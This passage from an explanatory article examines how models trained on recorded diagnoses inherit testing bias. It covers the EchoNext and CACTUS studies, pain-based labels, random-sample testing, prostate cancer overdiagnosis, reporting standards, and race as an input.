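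Larger validation studies have the same gap. The FDA cleared EchoNext in June 2026 (NewYork-Presbyterian, 2026). The evidence in the clearance record, reproduced by Innolitics (2026), came from 102,219 patients who all had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a public version of the model on 45,878 patients in Boston and reported an AUC of 0.790 in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. Half of these patients had their echocardiogram within two days of the ECG, and 47.2% had structural heart disease. Otabor and colleagues state that they did not evaluate screening of unselected people.

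Their study also shows that a patient can have the right test and still get the wrong label. When a scan report left a field empty, the researchers followed EchoNext's developers in counting that disease as absent. But only 11.5% of the reports graded aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. When they also checked the valve measurements, they found it in 278 of 40,606 patients they would otherwise have labelled healthy. Those 278 patients were only 0.7% of that group, but about one in eight of all aortic stenosis cases in the study.

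The CACTUS trial should come much closer to the idealised target. Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*. It covers patients aged 40 or over in eight emergency departments who have a high-risk ECG score, no earlier echocardiogram and no plan for one when their visit ends. Researchers randomly assign them to usual care or an echocardiogram. In the notation used earlier, the echocardiograms estimate the result under do(T = 1) for high-scoring patients whom doctors would have sent home, except any who don't attend. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) reported that the trial would end in 2026.

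CACTUS leaves out patients with low scores, so it can't measure how many cases the model misses. Measuring that requires people who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram regardless of their risk. The PREVUE-VALVE study recruited 3,000 people aged 65 to 85 at pharmacies across the United States and gave them both tests at home, according to the American College of Cardiology's *PREVUE-VALVE* (2025). Abbaoui and colleagues report that 8.2% had moderate or severe valve disease, nearly twice the earlier estimates. Running EchoNext on those ECGs would be a good test of how well it detects valve disease. *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025) describes a similar model, PRESENT-SHD, and includes data of this kind from a Brazilian population study whose protocol called for both tests.

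### Patients' pain as the label

Testing everyone does not help much if the reference test misses the same things in everyone, or misses more in some groups than in others. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from knee damage that the scale does not measure.

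*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses the study in which Pierson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They trained a model to predict each patient's reported pain, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray alone. The data came from 4,172 volunteers who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. All of them had X-rays and answered a pain questionnaire for a research project, so having a label did not depend on being referred for testing.

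On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist and 6.1 points among those with the same model score. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap, and the model for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%).

An X-ray can reveal a patient's race, so the model might have learned that Black patients report more pain without finding anything wrong in their knees. The researchers reported that its scores still predicted pain within each racial group. They also did a more convincing check by training it without any Black patients. That model could not learn a link between being Black and reporting pain, but it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Models trained on diverse samples of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much.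 The difference could come from learning about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or partly from recognising race.

This label is further from the idealised target than the other two. Pain is not a diagnosis, and a patient can have a damaged knee and little pain. The model also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. But the researchers could use reported pain to find errors in the reference test that they would have repeated by grading more X-rays on the same scale.

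### Expert panels

Many diseases have no single test good enough to serve as the reference, so researchers often ask a panel of specialists to decide each patient's diagnosis. The specialists read the whole file, including symptoms, test results and what happened to the patient later. They usually decide separately first, then discuss the cases they disagree on. A panel can correct a hasty diagnosis, or recognise a disease when several doctors each saw only some of its signs.

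A panel that reviews patients' files can't supply the result of a test that nobody did. Suppose two women have the same faulty heart valve, and only one has had an echocardiogram. The panel will diagnose the woman who had the test and probably call the other healthy, especially if her doctor never wrote down a symptom. Adding more specialists will not help, because they will all read the same file.

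A simpler form of review, in which trained staff read the notes, illustrates the limit. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment in Primary Care* used a representative sample of 525 patients aged 65 or over from 59 clinics. The staff found dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 45 of them (8.6%). A search for diagnosis codes and dementia drugs detected 60% of the 45 and missed the other 18.

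But the 60% is a share of the cases that someone had noticed and recorded. If the notes mentioned only half of the impaired patients, the search would have detected about 30% of all impaired patients. Although the sample represents the clinics' patients well, its labels still depend on which patients doctors had assessed.

Panels are more useful after everyone has had the tests, when they can settle borderline or conflicting results. They should be able to answer that a file contains too little information, and the developer should treat that answer as a missing label instead of a 0. If the panel reads the same ECG that the model uses, the model may appear more accurate than it is, because both can make the same mistake.

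### What 500 tests can establish

A developer does not need a cohort that takes decades to build. Suppose a health service draws 500 people at random from its untested patients, all of them take an accurate test, and 40 are positive. The estimated prevalence among the untested is 40 ÷ 500 = 8%. The standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) = 1.2 percentage points,

and the Wilson method, which works well for small percentages, gives a 95% interval of 5.9% to 10.7%.

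In the earlier example where doctors tested 30% of patients, the overall prevalence could be anywhere from 6% to 76% based on the records alone. With the sample, the estimate is 6% + 70% × 8% = 11.6%, with an interval of about 10% to 13.5%. Precision depends on the number of people tested and hardly at all on the size of the population, so 500 tests give nearly as precise an estimate for a million patients as for 20,000.

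An even smaller sample can settle some questions that records can't. In the example of 100 patients with identical records, the 80 untested patients might include about 32 ill people or just 2, depending on how doctors chose whom to test. Testing 20 of the 80 at random would find about 8 cases if 32 were ill, and probably none or one if 2 were.

Forty positive results are too few to train a model with many features, but they can be enough to show that a model is bad. If a model predicted 20 cases among the 500, the observed-to-expected ratio would be 2.0, with an interval of about 1.5 to 2.7. The AUC would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, which is too wide to choose between two decent models but narrow enough to detect a reversed ranking like the AUC of 0.38 in the heart study.

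Comparing groups takes more tests. If 250 people are tested in each of two groups and 20 in each test positive, the interval for each group's prevalence runs from about 5% to 12%. The service would have to test about 720 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between prevalences of 6% and 10%.

All these calculations assume that everyone invited takes the test. If some people decline, the service again has no test results for part of its sample. The next table assumes 500 completed tests with 40 positive results and ignores sampling error.

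| Share of invited people who take the test | Invitations needed | Possible prevalence among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 8% |
| 90% | 556 | 7% to 17% |
| 70% | 714 | 6% to 36% |
| 30%, as in the eRADAR trial | 1,667 | 2% to 72% |

Spending on reminders, transport or home visits may therefore be more useful than spending on a larger sample. The service can also randomly vary the invitations, for example by sending some people a voucher, and use the difference in results to estimate the risk among those who still decline, as the HIV researchers did.

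### Choosing whom to test at random

Random testing uses most of its tests on people who are well. In PREVUE-VALVE, the prevalence of valve disease was 8.2%, so finding each case took about 12 scans. Among the EchoNext patients whom the model had flagged and doctors had scanned, finding each case of structural heart disease took one or two scans.

The health service can reduce the waste by testing more people at high predicted risk, as long as it sets each person's probability of being tested itself. Suppose it has 10,000 untested patients, and a model puts 1,000 of them in a high-risk group. It tests 250 people chosen at random from that group and finds 75 cases, then tests 250 chosen at random from the other 9,000 and finds 10. Each person tested in the high-risk group represents 4 people, and each person tested in the other group represents 36, so the estimate is 75 × 4 + 10 × 36 = 660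 cases, or 6.6%. Testing 500 people chosen at random from all 10,000 would give an estimate about as precise, but it would find about 33 cases instead of 85.

The sample still has to include some low-risk people, or researchers won't learn which diagnoses the model misses in them. Whether it is fair to ask them to be tested depends largely on the test. An HbA1c reading from blood that a nurse is already taking costs little and adds almost no physical risk. Cardiac catheterisation would be very hard to justify in someone with no sign of heart disease, so researchers would have to use a safer test or rely on later adverse events.

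A test result can also cause harm. If 1% of a low-risk group is ill and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 85% of the positive results will be false. Before people agree to be tested, they should know that they were picked by chance, what a positive result would lead to, and that they can refuse. Some patients in the eRADAR trial did not want a memory assessment, and one of its researchers told Lozano that clinics should respect that choice.

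A health service could also allocate a small share of its ordinary tests at random every year. Suppose it does 10,000 tests, of which 20% are positive, and sets aside 200 for patients whom doctors would not have tested, 8% of whom are ill. If the 200 replace typical tests, the service finds 16 cases instead of 40. If they replace the tests least likely to find anything, there may be no net loss. In the heart attack study, only 1.1% of tests in the lowest-risk fifth led to treatment of a blockage. At that rate, the service would miss about 2 cases and find 16.

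## Costs and risks of training on an idealised target

Testing more people with better tests also finds disease that would never have harmed them, which is called overdiagnosis. These patients do have the disease, so they are not false positives. A model trained to predict the results of timely and accurate testing counts them as ill, and it counts more of them if the imagined test is more sensitive.

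### What counts as cancer

*Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019) raises this problem for programs that learn to detect cancer. The training labels usually come from pathologists, who examine biopsies under a microscope. Doctors want to find tumours that will cause symptoms or death, but a biopsy shows only what the cells look like on one day. In a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, Adamson and Welch write that there is "no single right answer to the question, 'What constitutes cancer?'"

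The Miami Herald opinion piece *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* argues that a Google Health program for reading mammograms could match pathologists' labels very well and still increase overdiagnosis. A program that reliably notices faint abnormalities will lead to more biopsies of small, early growths, which are the ones pathologists disagree about most.

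Prostate cancer shows how large the problem can be. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026) estimates that about 29% of men in their sixties and almost half of men over 80 have an undetected prostate cancer. Many of these cancers grow too slowly to cause symptoms. A model that predicted disease status perfectly would still give men in their sixties an average risk of about 29%, which is of little use to a doctor deciding whom to investigate.

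Prostate cancer screening usually starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. Repeated PSA tests save lives. *PSA Screening at 20 Years* (McCrear, 2026) cites a recent review that found, over 20 years, about 2 fewer deaths from prostate cancer and 6 fewer cancers that had spread for every 1,000 men invited to screening.

The number of men who are overdiagnosed is harder to estimate. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) used a UK trial in which some general practices invited men for a single PSA test and others did not. The test led to a cancer diagnosis in 1.19% of the invited men. After 15 years, 7.08% of the invited men and 6.94% of the others had a diagnosis. The difference of 0.14 percentage points implies that 12% of the cancers found at screening (95% confidence interval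 0% to 27%) would not have been diagnosed within those 15 years without the test.

That calculation leaves out deaths from other causes, which often come before a slow cancer causes symptoms. When the researchers allowed for them, estimated overdiagnosis rose to 16% of cancers found at age 50, 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. The model behind the committee's draft recommendation had estimated 28% at age 50 and 82% at 70. Brentnall called those figures substantial overestimates in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee*. The trial is the better guide, but only about a third of the invited men had a valid test, and the researchers assumed that cancers take equally long to cause symptoms at every age.

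The method also exaggerates overdiagnosis in groups whose harmful disease doctors often miss. It counts a cancer as overdiagnosed if nobody would have diagnosed it without screening, but in these groups some of those cancers would have gone on to harm the patient. The evidence is weakest for the same groups. The UK National Screening Committee reports that Black men are more likely to get prostate cancer, to wait longer for a diagnosis and to die of the disease, but that too few have been recruited into trials to show how well screening works for them. Its draft model estimated that 44% of the cancers found by yearly screening of Black men aged 55 to 60 would be overdiagnosed.

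### A clinic that tests everyone above 5%

Group B from the first section has 10,000 people, a true risk of 10% and a recorded risk of 2.8%. Suppose a clinic offers a test to everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, and everyone offered the test accepts it. The test detects 80% of cases, and 40% of the detected cases would never cause harm.

| | Model trained on recorded diagnoses | Model that predicts disease status |
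|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 2.8% | 10% |
| People tested | 0 | 10,000 |
| Cases found | 0 | 800 |
| Patients who may benefit | 0 | 480 |
| Overdiagnosed patients | 0 | 320 |

Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the second column is better only if the 480 useful diagnoses outweigh the 320 harmful ones. This requires the average overdiagnosis to do less than one and a half times as much harm as the average useful diagnosis does good. That condition is easy to meet when the treatment is a cheap and safe drug. It may be harder to meet when the treatment is prostate surgery, which can leave a man incontinent or impotent for life.

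The clinic should also reconsider its cut-off when it changes the target. With the old model, a recorded risk of 5% corresponded to a true risk of about 8% in Group A, where 65% of cases are recorded, and 18% in Group B, where 28% are. If the clinic keeps the 5% cut-off with the new model, it will treat the groups alike but test people at lower risk than before in both.

### Predicting harm instead of disease

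Predicting only disease that would harm the patient if untreated can change who is tested, but the test still detects harmless disease. In the example, this target lowers the predicted risk from 10% to 6%. That is still above the cut-off, so the clinic tests the same 10,000 people and finds the same 320 harmless cases. If 60% of cases were harmless, the predicted risk would be 4%, which is below the cut-off. The clinic would then test nobody, and 320 patients who might have benefited would go undiagnosed.

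Adjusting for overdiagnosis is more useful when the share of detected cancers that are harmless differs between patients. Suppose a PSA test would lead to a cancer diagnosis in 2% of men aged 50 and 3.5% of men aged 80. A model that predicts detectable cancer would rank the older men higher. But under the overdiagnosis rates of Brentnall and colleagues, 1.7% of the younger men and 1.5% of the older men have a cancer that would come to light within 15 years without the test, so the order reverses.

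Labels for this target are hard to find. Researchers could observe overdiagnosis directly by testing men, hiding the results and waiting to see who fell ill, but Brentnall and colleagues note that this would be unethical. Once a patient has had treatment, nobody can know what the disease would have done without it. Using later deaths as the label brings back the pneumonia problem, because deaths depend on treatment. The comparison of invited and uninvited men avoids this, but it gives only the share of cancers that were overdiagnosed, not which patients had them.

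Adamson and Welch propose a more practical label. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine each biopsy, and the program would learn three categories: all agree it is cancer, all agree it is not, and the panel disagrees. Patients in the third category could consider less invasive treatment. Labelling disagreement separately would stop developers from presenting doubtful cases as certain. But a panel can only judge the cells, and a cancer that every pathologist recognises may still be harmless to a man of 80 who will die of something else.

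Overdiagnosis also does less harm if doctors don't treat every disease they find. Many men with low-risk prostate cancer now have regular checks instead of surgery or radiotherapy. Brentnall and colleagues report that only about 8% of men diagnosed with low-risk cancer in England and Wales had radical treatment in 2021. The checks still cause anxiety, and some men later have treatment they didn't need.

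### Auditing a model that disagrees with the records

A developer who corrects for missed diagnoses has to defend predictions that the records contradict. In Group B, an auditor would find 1,000 predicted cases and 280 recorded ones. A second model that corrected too little and predicted a risk of 5% would match the records better, even though the first model is right. The auditor also could not tell from this comparison whether a correction had gone too far, as the correction for late diagnosis did in one simulation.

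The auditor can still check whether the developer's figures are consistent. The predicted risk, multiplied by the estimated share of cases that enter the records, should equal the recorded rate. For Group B, 10% × 28% = 2.8%, as it should. Figures that fail this check contain a mistake, but passing does not show that they are right, since 5.6% × 50% is also 2.8%. Giving an accurate test to 500 randomly chosen people from the group would distinguish between the two risks, because it would find about 50 cases if the risk were 10% and about 28 if it were 5.6%.

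Corrected and uncorrected models both rest on assumptions about untested patients, so an uncorrected model is no easier to audit for this purpose. Only the developer of a corrected model has to write the assumptions down, which lets an auditor ask for evidence for them.

Reporting standards help with part of this. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out 18 new or modified items for studies of diagnostic AI, after consulting more than 240 people. Researchers who follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* describe the reference standard (the test or judgement that supplies the correct diagnosis) in enough detail for others to repeat it. They also report:

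- why they chose it and what cut-offs they used;
- whether the people applying it knew the model's output;
- how they handled missing results;
- whether the data match how common the disease is among the intended patients;
- whether the model's outputs are stored and open to audit.

A careful reader could learn from the checklist items that a study included only patients whom doctors had chosen to test. But no item requires researchers to report testing rates for each group, and they need to report fairness checks only "if undertaken". In one completed copy, the entry for fairness checks is blank.

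The standards also require studies to describe their reference standard, but not to use a good one. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of programs that look for infection at the roots of teeth, makes this criticism of STARD-AI and four other guidelines. A study can satisfy every item even if its labels come from dentists reading the same X-ray as the program. One label mentioned in the review had a sensitivity of only 27% compared with tissue examination.

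Regulators have accepted similar gaps. For example, the FDA cleared EchoNext on evidence only from patients who had had a heart scan. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters is more demanding because it calls for accuracy data across skin tones.

### Inputs that make predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding an input can worsen a model's predictions of the true outcome when the training labels are biased. Developers commonly include every available input, on the theory that useless ones do no harm. The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests as a substitute for crimes. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of them. That person is nevertheless more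 likely to be arrested again. Adding the area as an input therefore improves predictions of future arrests but worsens predictions of future crimes.

The same can happen with diagnoses. In an invented example, all patients have one earlier illness on record, and half of them attend a clinic that tests often. Patients at the other clinic, which tests less often, are sicker, because a patient there with one recorded illness usually has others that doctors have missed.

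| | Clinic that tests often | Clinic that seldom tests |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 8% | 12% |
| Share with a new recorded diagnosis | 6% | 4% |
| Prediction without the clinic as an input | 5% | 5% |
| Prediction with the clinic as an input | 6% | 4% |

With the clinic as an input, the model fits the records perfectly but ranks the patients in the wrong order. Its mean squared error against the true risk rises from (3² + 7²) ÷ 2 = 29 squared percentage points to (2² + 8²) ÷ 2 = 34.

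The theorem gives the change in error from adding an input Z to a model that already uses X:

change in error = E[Var(Ỹ | X)] − E[Var(Ỹ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(ŷ, Y | X)],

where ŷ is the prediction that uses both. The first two terms together are the variation in the labels that Z explains, which is never negative. The last is the covariance between the new predictions and true disease among patients with the same X. In the example, the terms come to 1 − 2 × (−2) = 5, the rise from 29 to 34. Adding Z therefore makes predictions worse whenever it moves them in the wrong direction, and also when it moves them in the right direction but the link with true disease is too weak.

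When considering a single input with a linear effect, a developer should leave it out if, among otherwise similar patients, it is associated with more recorded disease but less true disease, or the reverse. The records show only its association with recorded disease.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on data about programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. They trained two models to predict medical costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. Whatever the size of the programme, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more people who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. This evidence is useful but limited, because the researchers had to use artificial data that imitate the original patients, and because a chronic disease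 counts only if it has been diagnosed, so the benchmark may share some of the bias.

The result is a reason to choose inputs carefully when training on records, but fewer inputs are not always better. If the errors in the labels are random, more information generally helps, so correcting the labels successfully would remove most of the problem. A developer can also use an input to estimate who gets tested but leave it out of the final model, as Chang and Wiens do with a patient's group.

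### Race as an input

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop bowel cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease raised the odds by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably because Black participants' family histories were less complete. Black participants were more likely to say they didn't know their family history, and fewer reported a relative with bowel cancer, although they developed the disease slightly more often themselves.

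A model without race gave "no family history" the same weight for everyone and underestimated the risk of Black participants. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history differ by race, improved calibration in both groups. The share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66% to 74%. The AUC hardly changed (0.606 to 0.613), so the gain was mostly in calibration and in who would be offered screening.

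The two papers are compatible because they concern different faults in the data. Including race helps a model weight family history by how reliably it is recorded, which addresses a faulty input. But when missed diagnoses make the label faulty, a model that includes race can learn how often doctors overlook the disease in each group. In the two-group example, adding the group as an input lowers the predicted risk in Group B from 4.6% to 2.8%, although the true risk is 10%. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased. Their outcome came from surveys, cancer registries and death records, which could also miss cancers, though the results held under other definitions of the outcome.

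Many datasets have both faults. Family history is often recorded unequally. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found differences in recording by sex, race, ethnicity and language among 522,105 US patients. The records then can't show whether to include race. Yan described this problem for group characteristics in general.

Critics also object to using race even if it improves predictions. According to *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, they fear that it makes a social category look biological. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes an earlier adjustment that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. That adjustment was based on a conjecture about muscle mass. Zink and colleagues' adjustment has a much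 better basis, measured differences in how well family history predicts cancer, but asking every patient about their relatives more carefully would address the cause of those differences.

### More need than tests

A corrected model often predicts more disease than a health service can investigate. In the two-group example, a clinic that tests everyone above 5% needs 10,000 tests under the old target, all for Group A, and 20,000 under the new one. If it still has only 10,000, it can't use predicted risk to choose between the groups, because their risks are equal. Testing Group A would find 900 cases and testing Group B would find 800, because the test is less sensitive in Group B. A clinic that wanted to find the most cases would therefore test only Group A again. Splitting the tests equally would treat the groups alike but find 850 cases, 50 fewer than testing only Group A.

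Extra tests can also delay care for other patients. Respondents to the UK committee's consultation argued that unnecessary biopsies would hold up patients who needed treatment. The committee answered that no reliable data exist on such delays, and it left the delays out of its model.

A service can raise the cut-off to offer fewer tests and still use the larger estimate to argue for more funding. But it should decide how to ration tests before it adopts the model. Otherwise, the tests will probably go to the patients who are easiest to reach.

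### Disagreement over the ideal

The dispute over prostate screening supports Tal's warning that people may define the target differently. The UK committee recommends a PSA test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. The American Cancer Society now advises a test every two years for men at average risk aged 50 to 69, and earlier testing for men at high risk, according to *American Cancer Society changes prostate cancer screening guidelines* (Scripps News, 2026). *Guideline recommends regular prostate cancer screening for men* (Leiser, 2026) reports that "average risk" typically excludes Black men. The UK committee says it lacks the data to judge screening for Black men, though *Prostate cancer* (The BMJ, 2026) reports that all Black men in England aged 45 to 74 will be invited to join a screening trial.

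Better data will not settle all of this. Of 974 responses to the committee's draft, 834 disagreed with it and 41 agreed. Some respondents considered the side effects of treatment acceptable in exchange for survival. Frank Chinegwundoh, a urologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that "men can decide for themselves" whether to be screened. But the committee has to consider everyone it would invite for screening, and whether the benefits come at a reasonable cost to the health service.

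The responses are not a fair sample of patients' views. Most came from members of the public who chose to write in, and many described a cancer found by a PSA test. These men understandably believe the test saved them, but none can know whether his cancer would ever have caused harm.

As Zezulka and Genin's warning implies, a score that builds in one side's preferences would be of little use to the other. A developer can instead report the risk of disease separately from the estimated chance that the disease would cause harm.

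### When to keep the recorded diagnosis

The recorded diagnosis remains the right target for planning staffing and budgets if testing will not change. It is also useful for technical checks, and Tal accepts that comparing predictions with recorded diagnoses can reveal overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data.

Correction may not be worth the risk when doctors already find nearly every case. If 95% of cases enter the records in every group, an uncorrected model has an observed-to-expected ratio of about 1.05. In the simulation where the model was overcorrected for late diagnosis, the ratio was 0.90, which is further from the ideal value of 1.

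When most undetected disease is harmless, recorded diagnoses can also be closer to what doctors want to predict. A man whose prostate cancer was found through symptoms is more likely to need treatment than one whose cancer only a perfect test would find. Records still omit harmful cancers in groups that doctors neglect, so a developer may prefer the reference-group version of the target, which corrects for that neglect without counting every detectable cancer.
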